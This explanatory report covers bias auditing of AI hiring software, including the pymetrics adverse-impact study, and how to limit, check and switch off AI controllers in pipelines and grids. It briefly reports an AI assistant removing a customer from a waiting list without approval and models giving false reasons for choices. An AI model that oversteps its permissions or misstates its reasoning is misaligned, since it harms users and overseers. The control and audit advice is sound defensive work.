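Language models tend to prefer CVs they wrote themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that they ranked their own versions above ones written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality, and that larger models did so more strongly. Progress in AI may therefore not remove this bias. An applicant who happens to use the same model as the employer gains an advantage, and once applicants know this, more of them will use that model. To test for the bias, an employer can have several models rewrite the same CV without changing the facts and compare the scores the hiring system gives each version.

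*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) examines how screening results change when a CV is presented differently but the applicant's competence stays the same. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* investigates whether software that compares two CVs side by side favours whichever comes first. Running each pair in both orders takes twice as long but exposes any such bias.

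Some models score a CV differently when it includes a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with and without names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the CV had a name, whether a man's or a woman's, and one Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher. A test that only compares men's names with women's would miss both effects. They matter if the software has no name for some applicants, for instance because it cannot read the top of the page.

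There is less evidence about invented qualifications. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes described two applicants as equally qualified but gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar. An employer can test for invented qualifications by removing a required licence from a set of CVs and checking whether the software still credits the applicants with it. A hospital should stop the project if the software does this even once with a nursing licence, unless somebody checks every licence separately.

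### Amazon's abandoned tool

The best-known early failure is a CV-screening tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped because it discriminated against women. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports that the tool marked down graduates of women's colleges. The usual explanation is that it had learned from past applications, which came mostly from men.

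Amazon's tool put graduates of women's colleges at a disadvantage, while the newer models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment favoured members of Black universities' alumni groups. An employer that looks only for the kind of bias Amazon found could miss bias in the opposite direction, which is more common in recent language models. The Amazon case is also poor evidence of how often hiring software discriminates, because it became famous for failing.

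### How the software compares with people

An employer deciding whether to delegate screening needs to know whether the software is worse than its recruiters. The best benchmark is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, for which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points from the same experiment, after adjusting for differences between employers and occupations.

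GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points was thus about as large as the human one. The newer models that Gao and colleagues tested appear to treat Black applicants better than the average large employer does, though several are instead unfair to White applicants and men. The comparison is rough, because the effect of a gap depends on how many applicants are accepted overall. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of only 3.2 points, but callbacks were so rare that applicants with White names were 50% more likely to get one. The same gap would make little difference if software accepted 80% of applicants.

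The racial gap also varied widely between employers, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about one large employer in seven has no gap or favours Black names, and about one in six has a gap of 4 points or more. A slightly biased model could make hiring less fair at the first kind of company and fairer at the second. The average gender gap was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Each employer should therefore put the same paired applications through its own recruiters and the software before deciding whether to use the software.

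People can also fail to reward qualifications. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the same experiment, reports that a two-year college degree did not significantly change the chance of a reply. The degree may have been irrelevant to those jobs, but an employer that criticises software for overlooking a qualification should check whether its own recruiters notice it.

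Paired applications cannot show who would be good at the job, because the applicants don't exist. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied real applicants. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, received about 70,000 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial screening were assigned at random to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Recruiters then read or listened to every interview and made all the hiring decisions.

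Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter, an increase of 12%. Assignment to the AI also raised the number who started work by 18% and the number still employed after a month by 17%. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and 3.3% of those it interviewed reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by people. However, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the AI's interviews had technical faults. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

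Random assignment partly gets around the problem of missing outcomes. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, but both groups started out alike, so the process that produced more successful employees per 1,000 applicants was better by that measure. The higher offer rate alone would prove little, because recruiters may have been more generous when somebody else had done the interview. The rise in people who started and stayed for a month is better evidence. That is a short time to judge an employee, but *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), the latest version of the work, also reports that those hired were no less productive.

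In the experiment, the AI asked the interview questions and people judged the answers. The AI rejected nobody, although *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a Chicago Booth article from Jabarian's own university, describes the experiment as an evaluation of machine screening. The experiment is good evidence for delegating interviews for entry-level jobs at one company, but weak evidence for letting software decide who gets an interview.

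The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the experiment ended, Jabarian took an unpaid position there as chief AI economist, and he received research funding from Google Cloud. Random assignment and a plan registered in advance leave less room for bias than a supplier's usual case study, but someone without those ties should repeat the experiment elsewhere.

*Better Together* (2025) shows how much weaker the evidence can be without such a comparison. Of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview, 1,108 completed it. Recruiters who saw the AI's reports chose people with weaker CVs but stronger skills. The AI itself had assessed those skills, so the result partly shows that recruiters followed its reports. The paper acknowledges that the people who completed the interview may also have wanted the job more.

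A large employer could copy Jabarian and Henkel's design by sending half its applicants through the old process and half through the new one, then counting how many from each half are doing well after six months. It would need about 12,000 applicants in each half to reliably detect a difference in offer rates as small as the one they found. A company with 500 applicants a year cannot run such a test alone. It could ask the supplier for a randomised trial across several clients, with an outsider analysing the results, and keep reading applications itself until the supplier has run one.

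## Auditing a hiring system in use

Once a hiring system is screening real applicants, an employer can count those it rejects for each job. Outsiders can rarely do this because vendors keep their records private. The main exception is the pymetrics study, in which Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

### What the pymetrics records contain

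The models scored applicants only on their results in the online games and never received their name, race, gender or age. In Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana describes one game, about popping balloons, that measures willingness to take risks. The researchers counted every score below 0.5 as a rejection, as pymetrics does in its own published analyses.

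Each applicant kept the same ID number across employers, so the researchers could follow one person from company to company. About 84% of people applied for a single position, but 534,180 applied for two or more.

The records are missing race for about 60% of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Only 3.6% of all applicants identified as Black, and only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the affected people and positions. Their percentages could also be too high or too low if applicants who gave their race differ from those who did not.

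### The test for adverse impact

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a hiring step advances. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) looks for adverse impact, a disparity worth investigating, by comparing these rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The ratio has to be below 0.8, which is why people call this the four-fifths rule. The gap must also be too large to put down to chance, which a second formula checks:

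z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the group with the highest selection rate, s₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the other group, and p is the share of all applicants in the two groups who passed. A z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. If the software treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 20.

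Suppose 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants pass, an impact ratio of 0.70. With 50 applicants from each group, z is only 1.5, so the job does not meet the test for adverse impact. With 84 from each group, z just reaches the threshold of 1.96, and with 1,000 it is 6.8. Even with 84, an auditor would miss a real gap of this size about half the time, because the observed gap will often be a little smaller than the real one. Finding no adverse impact in a job with few applicants is therefore weak evidence that there is no gap.

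The ratio can also make a disparity look small when most people pass. If software rejects 5% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 80/95, or 0.84, which is above the limit even though the software rejects Black applicants four times as often. An auditor should also compare the rejection rates.

The EEOC has been preparing to rescind the guidelines behind this test, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Employers can keep using the test's arithmetic even if the guidelines are rescinded.

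### How combining jobs hides a disparity

Which applications an auditor counts together can determine the result. In the example below, each group sends the same number of applications to each job.

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 70% | 60% | 0.86 for White applicants |
| Job B | 35% | 50% | 0.70 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs together | 52.5% | 55% | 0.95 for Black applicants |

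The combined figure looks almost equal because Black applicants' advantage in job A offsets most of their disadvantage in job B. Black applicants who applied only for job B still face the full disadvantage.

Combining results from different jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose the software passes 80% of both White and Black applicants for job A, and 40% of both for job B. If four-fifths of White applicants choose job A and four-fifths of Black applicants choose job B, the combined selection rates are 72% and 48%, a ratio of 0.67. The difference comes entirely from which job people applied for.

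Researchers at pymetrics had published a combined analysis that found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled all the applications, but they found at least one when they tested each position separately.

| Group | Combined selection rate | Combined impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
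|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.87% |

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some failures by chance, so the researchers used a correction that limits false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags. Without the correction, 136 positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants. The results for Hispanic applicants also suggest that chance doesn't explain the findings for Black applicants. Slightly fewer applicants identified as Hispanic than as Black, so chance alone should have flagged at least as many positions for Hispanic applicants, but the test flagged only six.

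If the hiring system had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions as often as the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. The 11,513 are 29% of the applications Black applicants sent to those positions.

Testing similar jobs as a group is still too coarse to detect adverse impact in individual positions. When the researchers combined positions by occupation, only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8. When they tested each position separately, eight of 48 computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with two of 64 sales positions.

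Testing for gender alone would have found little adverse impact, with 1.75% of positions showing it against women and 0.1% against men. But when race and gender were tested together, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35%. These two shares aren't directly comparable with the 25.87% above, because the combined test compares each group with the most selected combination of race and gender.

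Press coverage has been imprecise about some of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers themselves, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the system discriminated against them, but that figure is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 30.7%. The summary also says the tools "increase racial bias", which the study could not establish because nobody measured how recruiters would have treated the same people.

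### Why neutral games gave unequal results

Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) that nobody knows what caused the disparities. Bana told Smith her guess is that behaviour in the games partly reflects race. Someone close to the poverty line may take fewer risks in a balloon game than someone who has never missed a meal. Training could also contribute, because each model learned from an employer's current staff, who may not have been diverse.

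The vendor, pymetrics, tries to remove bias from each model during development. Outside researchers whom it paid to inspect seven models confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation is that later applicants for a given job differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model. If so, a model could pass before deployment and fail in use, and only a count of real applicants would reveal the failure.

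### Being turned down everywhere

A shared vendor can also harm people who belong to no disadvantaged group. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by four of the same researchers and a colleague, proposed that when employers' systems share components, more people will get the same result wherever they apply. The pymetrics records made it possible to test this hypothesis on real applicants.

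Among people who applied to four positions, 10%, or about 3,600 people, received "do not recommend" for all four. Among the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4%, or only about 20 people, received it for all ten.

It is tempting to judge the 4% against the average rejection rate of 41.8%. If every decision were an independent draw at that rate, the chance of ten rejections would be

0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.00016, or 0.016%

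The observed rate is about 250 times higher, but much of that difference could have nothing to do with shared software. Some positions reject far more people than others, and some applicants apply mostly to those. Suppose half of all applicants apply to ten positions that each reject 20% of people, and the other half apply to ten that each reject 64%. The average rejection rate is 42%, close to that in the real data. If no algorithm were shared and every decision were independent, about 1.2% of the second half and almost none of the first would be rejected everywhere, or about 0.6% of all applicants. That is more than 30 times the rate calculated from the 42% average alone.

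Bommasani and colleagues therefore used a baseline that takes account of where each person applied. For an applicant who chose k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the chance of independent rejection by all of them is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

and the baseline is the average of this over all applicants who chose k positions. It amounts to asking how often k strangers, each applying to one of those positions, would all fail. Anything above the baseline means that the same people are failing repeatedly.

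The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications, and the overall difference was far too large to be due to chance (χ² = 18,481, p < 0.001). The researchers show the baseline for ten applications only on a graph. The closest figure they print is from a simulation, where just under 0.1% of applicants would be rejected everywhere after ten applications if decisions were independent. That is roughly six times the naive 0.016% and still far below 4%, though the simulated applicants did not choose the same positions as the 522 real ones.

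For the simulation, pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and produced usable results for 939 of them, none of whom were rejected by every model. The researchers then let each simulated applicant apply more widely than in reality, to positions that had attracted some of the same people. Applicants had to apply to 25 positions, instead of ten, before fewer than 0.1% were rejected from all of them.

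The least successful of the 939 applicants got a recommendation from 52 models, about 11% of the total. If that person had applied to ten positions at random, there would have been about a one in three chance that all ten rejected them. Applying widely would eventually have worked, but the applicant could not have known which models to try, or that several employers were using the same vendor.

Two mechanisms could produce these repeated rejections. In 142 pairs of employers, both used at least one identical model, so an applicant rejected by that model at one employer would also be rejected by it at the other. But very few applicants were scored by the same model twice. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same stored game results, so playing badly on a train with a poor connection could count against someone at one employer after another for most of a year.

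Real differences between applicants could also explain part of the excess. If some people are poorly suited to most of these jobs, even employers with unrelated methods would tend to reject the same ones. The researchers found no such excess in the 83,000-application experiment, but its applicants were invented and designed to be equally appealing, so employers would have had little reason to reject the same ones. The result supports the baseline arithmetic but does not show how often separate employers would agree about real people.

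Philosophers also disagree about whether rejection by a shared algorithm is a separate wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out an argument from Kathleen Creel, one of the pymetrics researchers, that people shut out by such a system could reasonably object to it. The argument holds only if a feasible, cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, not just different ones. An employer can cheaply meet part of that condition by letting rejected applicants retake the assessment or by reading some of their applications.

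### Limits of the study and the vendor's response

The records do not include how anyone performed at work, so we cannot tell from the study whether the models rejected the right people. This matters most for the findings about repeated rejection. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate regardless of the applicants' quality, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, and the researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a fairer model that worked as well.

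The study also covers only the models' recommendations. Employers made the final decisions, and the researchers do not know how managers used the labels. The models date from 2018 to 2022 and scored games, so the 10.6% is not an estimate for a language model that reads CVs. Some of the affected positions may also be outside the United States, where the US test has no legal force. The method still applies to newer systems, as does the warning that a combined result can hide large differences between jobs.

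No detailed reply from the vendor appears to be public. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. The company had voluntarily supplied the data under an agreement that gave it 30 days to review the paper and ask for confidential information to be removed, but did not let it block the findings. In Marketplace's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*, Bana says the company actively tries to eliminate bias.

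The closest thing to a company position is pymetrics' public summary, *Understanding Your Assessment*. It describes an annual audit that an outside firm, BABL AI, conducts to comply with New York City's audit law, using the same 0.8 limit. Both the audit and the study could be accurate, since a vendor can pass a combined test even if many of its clients' jobs fail when tested separately. An employer that receives an audit certificate should ask which applications the auditor counted together.

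### An audit procedure for employers

An employer can do most of this with its own records and a spreadsheet. It needs a voluntary form asking applicants for their race and gender, whose answers recruiters and the software never see. Without this data, the employer cannot find out whether it has the problem. For each application, it should also record the job, the model version, the cut-off, the score, whether a person opened the application, and the final decision.

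The 0.8 and 1.96 limits in the table come from the US test. The other thresholds are suggestions, which an employer should adjust to its own numbers before the system goes live.

| What to measure for each job | How often | Investigate if | Stop automatic rejections if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio and z for each group | Monthly, using all applications since the model or cut-off last changed | The ratio is below 0.8 but z is below 1.96 | The ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96 |
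| Share of all applicants who pass | Monthly | It moves by more than 10 points, with at least 200 applications | Nobody can explain the change within a week |
| Interview results of rejected applicants let through at random | Quarterly | The gap between them and recommended applicants is shrinking | They do about as well as recommended applicants, with at least 100 interviews in each group |
| Applicants rejected for every job they tried | Quarterly | The rate is above the baseline | A software error or an out-of-date score caused the rejections |

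The random sample repeats the blind interviews from the pre-purchase test. Employers are more likely to skip it than the other checks because it means interviewing people the software rejected. Bana recommended the sample to Smith and said employers should repeat it regularly, because the work probably changes faster than the algorithm does. For an average pymetrics position, interviewing 5% of the rejected applicants would add about 50 interviews. After six months, the employer can also compare the job performance of people hired through the sample with that of people hired on the software's recommendation.

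Many jobs will have too few applicants for the monthly ratio to be conclusive. The average position in the pymetrics records received fewer than 90 applications in total from people who identified as Black. An auditor can combine jobs that share a model and a cut-off, provided they calculate the gap within each job and then average the gaps, since adding up the raw totals would bring back the pooling problem. If a job has only 40 applicants a year, a recruiter can read all the rejected applications in an afternoon and will learn more from them than from any ratio.

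Frequent checks also raise more false alarms. A fair system that an employer tests every month has more than a one-in-20 chance of crossing the 1.96 line during the year. Suspending the system when that happens seems right for a single job, because some weeks of extra reading do less harm than a missed problem, which would deny people jobs. An employer testing hundreds of jobs should apply the same kind of correction the researchers used, or false alarms will always keep the system suspended for a few of them. The employer can start with the busiest jobs, since under a quarter of positions accounted for 80% of the applications affected by adverse impact against Black applicants.

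During a suspension, the software should stop rejecting applicants for that job, and people should review the rejections it has made since the last clean audit. The employer should notify the vendor and ask whether other clients use the same model. Before automatic rejections resume, the vendor should run the corrected model on the saved applications, and the employer should check that the impact ratio has recovered and that the model still selects qualified people over unqualified ones. The second check is needed because a model that passes everyone would also have a perfect impact ratio.

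Some of the evidence is available only from the vendor. An employer can measure repeated rejection across its own vacancies, but only the vendor can measure it across employers. An employer's contract should require the selection rates and applicant numbers for each model and position, as Bommasani advised in the same interview. The employer should also ask how many others use its model, how long the vendor reuses an applicant's results, and whether applicants can retake the assessment before that period ends.

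## Limiting the AI's powers and building a fallback

Even after thorough testing, an operator can't be sure how an AI controller will behave in a rare emergency. The operator has more control over how much damage a mistake can do, because it decides what the AI can access and what takes over when the AI fails. Setting the access limits first helps, because they reduce what the fallback has to handle.

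### The lowest authority that brings the benefit

CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to ask first whether an established tool would do the job without AI. If AI is worth using, how much authority it needs depends on how fast the benefit disappears while it waits for a person's approval. A pumping schedule that uses cheap night-time electricity loses little value if a controller takes ten minutes to check it, so the AI can wait for approval before acting. Pump speed adjustments made every few seconds cannot wait that long, so the AI would have to make them while a person watches.

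One AI can have different levels of authority for different tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen would let AI act alone where people are too slow, such as balancing load within milliseconds, but would require human approval before it restores service after an outage. Relays and governors already do most of the work that is too fast for people, which narrows the case for an AI that acts alone.

The operator then has to build the chosen level into the AI's account. The most detailed advice on this is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The paper recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. The system should check those permissions at every action, because an approval given at start-up can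 go out of date. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions, and the people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval.

Broad permissions can cause trouble even when an agent keeps to its task. GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes in Australia earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. An agent with permission to "manage switching" could restore power to one district by cutting off another. A utility could instead let the agent close 12 named breakers and open none. The utility could also cap the size of each change, the measure that stopped the collapses in RAND's simulated grid.

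### Sending data out without letting the AI in

An AI that only advises does not need to connect to the control network. CISA recommends that the plant push copies of its data out, preferably through a one-way link, so that the AI never has a standing connection into the plant. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no route back to the pumps, and neither does an AI agent that tries to take a shortcut.

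An AI that acts needs some way to send commands, so this protection is weaker. The company can still restrict what the return path carries. For example, a program on the plant's side could accept only a proposed pump speed, sent as one number in a fixed format, and discard everything else. The AI could still propose a bad speed, but it could not use that path to change an alarm setting.

CISA also suggests asking whether a product can run on site without a continuous connection to its supplier, and specifying in the contract when the operator may disable the product's AI features. The contract term matters because some equipment now comes with AI built in.

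### Keeping the protection system separate

A trip is a protection system that shuts equipment down when a reading passes a limit. It is of little use if whatever pushed the reading over the limit can also disable the trip. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises sites with major hazards to keep trips sufficiently independent of the control system, and to consider everything the two might share, including sensors, wiring, power supplies and maintenance staff. HSE wrote this advice for ordinary control software, and it matters more for an AI whose behaviour is harder to predict. The AI should not have permission to change a trip's setting, silence the trip or reset it. If a device accepts new settings over a network, the company can require someone to turn a key on the device first.

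An AI can also weaken this protection without changing the trip, by making it necessary more often. Suppose pressure in a pipeline reaches the trip's setting once in ten years, and the trip fails one time in 100. The pipe then goes over its limit about once in 1,000 years. If an AI runs the line harder, so that pressure reaches that setting once a year, the pipe goes over its limit about once in 100 years. A person in place of the trip would usually be less reliable. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, or one time in 100 where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms and training.

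The one-in-100 figure also depends on regular tests, because a trip can break without anyone noticing. If a trip breaks once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, it will stay broken for about six months each time, or 1% of the time. If staff test it every five years, that rises to 5%. An AI that plans maintenance should therefore have no power to postpone these tests.

### Checking each action before it takes effect

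Runtime assurance acts earlier than a trip, which responds only once trouble has begun. A small program checks each action the AI proposes and lets the safe ones through. If an action fails the check, a simpler backup controller takes over. Engineers call the version that switches between two controllers the Simplex architecture.

Fighter jets already use runtime assurance to protect human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only the jet's path and a map of the terrain, so it would have worked the same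 way whatever was wrong with the pilot.

Being within the limits at this moment is not enough. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a state x as safe if

φ(t, x) is within the limits for every t ≥ 0

where φ(t, x) is the state the system reaches after the backup controller has run for a time t, starting from x. The checker has to switch to the backup while this is still true.

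The backup can be far less capable than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it only has to maintain or recover safety. But a weak backup gives the AI less freedom to act, because the checker has to step in sooner. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, add that this freedom also depends on how precisely engineers know the range of states from which the backup can recover. A company that wants more from its AI may therefore do better to improve the backup.

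The checker does not depend on how the AI chose its action, so engineers do not have to verify the checker again whenever the AI changes. This eases the problem that each update restarts the AI's safety record, at least for the harms the checker covers. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller.

Runtime assurance is harder on a grid, which often has no safe way to stop, so the backup has to be able to act. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tested a checker on a small simulated grid that had just lost a line. A simple trained agent kept the grid running for 50 of 200 steps on its own and for 158 with the checker. Even with the checker, the most heavily loaded line peaked at an average of 114% of its limit. According to the appendix, the checker looked one step ahead and replaced any action it rejected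 with no action, which does nothing for a grid that is already overloaded. A better-designed agent with a checker lasted all 200 steps. This evidence is weak, since it comes from 20 simulated runs and the paper contains unfinished drafting notes.

### A pipeline with a limit of 70 bar

Suppose a section of oil pipeline has a pressure limit of 70 bar, and an AI sets the pump speed. Before a new speed takes effect, the checker calculates the highest pressure it would cause over the next ten minutes. In tests, these predictions were wrong by up to 3 bar. The checker therefore approves a speed only if

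predicted pressure + 3 bar ≤ 70 bar

which means a prediction of 67 bar at most. A prediction of 66 passes, because the true pressure should not exceed 69. A prediction of 68 fails, because the true pressure could be 71, and the backup controller slows the pumps to a speed that engineers have already shown to be safe. The backup should also take over if the AI's answer arrives late. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, recommend this for neural networks because their computing time varies. They also run the network in an isolated part of the computer, so that a fault or cyberattack there cannot reach the checker.

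The 3 bar margin reduces throughput slightly. Flow through a long pipe rises roughly with the square root of the driving pressure. If the oil leaves the pipe at close to zero pressure on level ground, running at 67 bar moves √(67/70), or 97.8%, of what 70 bar would. A line that could carry 100,000 barrels a day would carry about 2,200 fewer, but only on days when the company wants the line full. Halving the prediction error would recover about half of that, and doing so requires a better model of the pipe rather than a better AI. The company should also compare the result with what its controllers do now. If they keep to 65 bar to be careful, an AI limited to 67 would still move about 1.5% more oil.

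The figure of 3 bar is uncertain. If it is the largest error in 3,000 test predictions, the 3/n rule means that up to one prediction in 1,000 could have a larger error. With one check a minute, that would be more than one a day. Most of these errors would be harmless, because the line would not be at its ceiling at the time.

A faulty sensor is more dangerous. Suppose the pressure sensor reads 4 bar too low, so a true pressure of 69 bar appears as 65. The checker could approve a speed that adds 2 bar because it predicts a pressure of 67, but the true pressure would reach 71. The AI and the backup controller would make the same mistake if they used the same sensor. Software can catch some bad readings, but it may miss a sensor that goes wrong slowly.

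So the line still needs an independent trip with its own sensor and its own means of stopping the pumps. The trip also protects against pressure rises that the AI did not cause. If someone shuts a valve at a terminal 50 km away, the pressure increases without a new pump command for the checker to examine.

The trip has to act slightly below the limit, perhaps at 69 bar, because pressure can keep rising while the pumps slow down. An action that the checker approved at a predicted 67 bar could set off the trip if the prediction was 3 bar too low. If this happens more than very rarely, the company should lower the checker's ceiling to below 66 bar and leave the trip where it is.

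### When to return to the fallback

The checker reviews one action at a time, so it can miss a gradual decline. CISA advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI's performance or safety falls too low, but gives no figures. The company should choose these thresholds in advance, as with the test results that would stop a project. The values below are suggestions for the 70-bar pipeline.

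| Reading | Possible problem | Return to the fallback if |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pressure compared with the prediction | The 3 bar margin is too small | The pressure exceeds the prediction by more than 3 bar, even once |
| Average prediction error over a week | Drift | It is more than 1 bar in either direction |
| Actions the checker refuses | Conditions unlike the AI's training data | There are more than ten in a day, compared with one or two in tests |
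| Two sensors at the same point | A faulty sensor | They differ by more than 2 bar for a minute |
| The independent trip | Several possible causes | It acts at all |

The weekly average catches drift that the first test would miss. If the company starts pumping a thicker oil, predictions might run 1.5 bar too low, using up half the safety margin without any single error passing 3 bar.

A rise in refusals by the checker is also an early warning. In the simulated grid with a lost line, the checker overruled the simple agent about 24 times per run, but it overruled the agent that coped well only once in four runs.

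The company also has to decide when the AI gets control back. If the AI regained control as soon as the predicted pressure fell to 66.9 bar, it might speed up the pumps, fail the check again and lose control within minutes. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, and Hobbs and colleagues write that it can wear out equipment. The backup could instead stay in control until the pressure has been below 63 bar for half an hour and a human controller agrees to hand control back. After any of the events in the table, the AI should stay off until someone has found the cause.

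### What the security agencies advise

Several of these measures appear in the guidance that CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. It sets out four principles for owners of critical infrastructure:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers build it securely.
- Consider whether AI suits the operational technology in question, including its data and its suppliers.
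- Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
- Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations.

The guidance advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies do not prohibit such control or say how much is too much, so two companies could follow the advice and still give AI very different amounts of control.

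The guidance is firmer about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. That wording still allows a language model to draft a maintenance plan that an engineer reviews, but it should rule out using one as the checker or the trip, because both make safety decisions.

The guidance is voluntary, as is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) and its partners released on 1 May. The later guidance is stricter and advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out switching high-voltage lines. However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote it mainly for ordinary computer networks, and they refer readers to the December guidance for operational technology.

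Two of its recommendations need changing for a grid or pipeline. It suggests that a second agent check new tasks against policy, but if both agents are built on the same model, they could make the same mistake. A fixed calculation is safer where one exists. It also says agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That works for a payment, but an agent that stops halfway through a switching sequence needs a backup that can finish or reverse the sequence.

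### The same limits in hiring

An employer can let software advance applicants without letting it reject them. The software's account would have permission to move an application to the interview stage, but not to close one or send a rejection. Based on the pymetrics figures, that would leave a recruiter with about 84 hours of reading for an average position. If the employer cannot spare that time, the applications left unread are in effect rejected by the software, and recruiters should at least read a random sample of them.

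Hiring software lacks an automatic trip, but an employer can also build a simple one. Suppose 58% of applicants normally pass. A small program outside the vendor's software could hold all rejections for review whenever fewer than 43 of the last 100 applicants passed. Chance alone would cause that in about one batch in 1,000. The program would catch a sudden fault, such as the software becoming unable to read a common file type, but it would probably miss a fault that affected a small group. If a tenth of applicants had foreign degrees and the software rejected them all, the pass rate would fall by only about six points, so the employer still needs the separate counts for each group.

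Applicants also need another way to be considered, such as a written application that a recruiter reads, or a chance to retake the test. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If a recruiter reviews everyone it rejected, and makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, only 4% of qualified applicants are rejected both times. If the same vendor's model does the review instead, it will probably repeat the first result, and the share rejected both times will be close to 20%.

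This is a good reason not to use one vendor for every stage, but adding vendors can also do harm. If applicants must pass three tools in a row, and each independently rejects 20% of qualified people, only 51% of qualified applicants will get through. A second vendor helps when its tool can advance applicants whom the first rejected. Using more than one vendor also makes it easier to withdraw a faulty tool, because the employer can suspend one stage without stopping all its hiring.

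### Switching the AI off

Operators need a way to switch off the AI and need to know what happens when they use it. In follow-up advice in July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents among the controls an organisation may need. Halting the AI may not be enough, because commands it has already sent could still be waiting in a queue. The off switch should also cancel those commands, withdraw the AI's access and show the operator any unfinished tasks.

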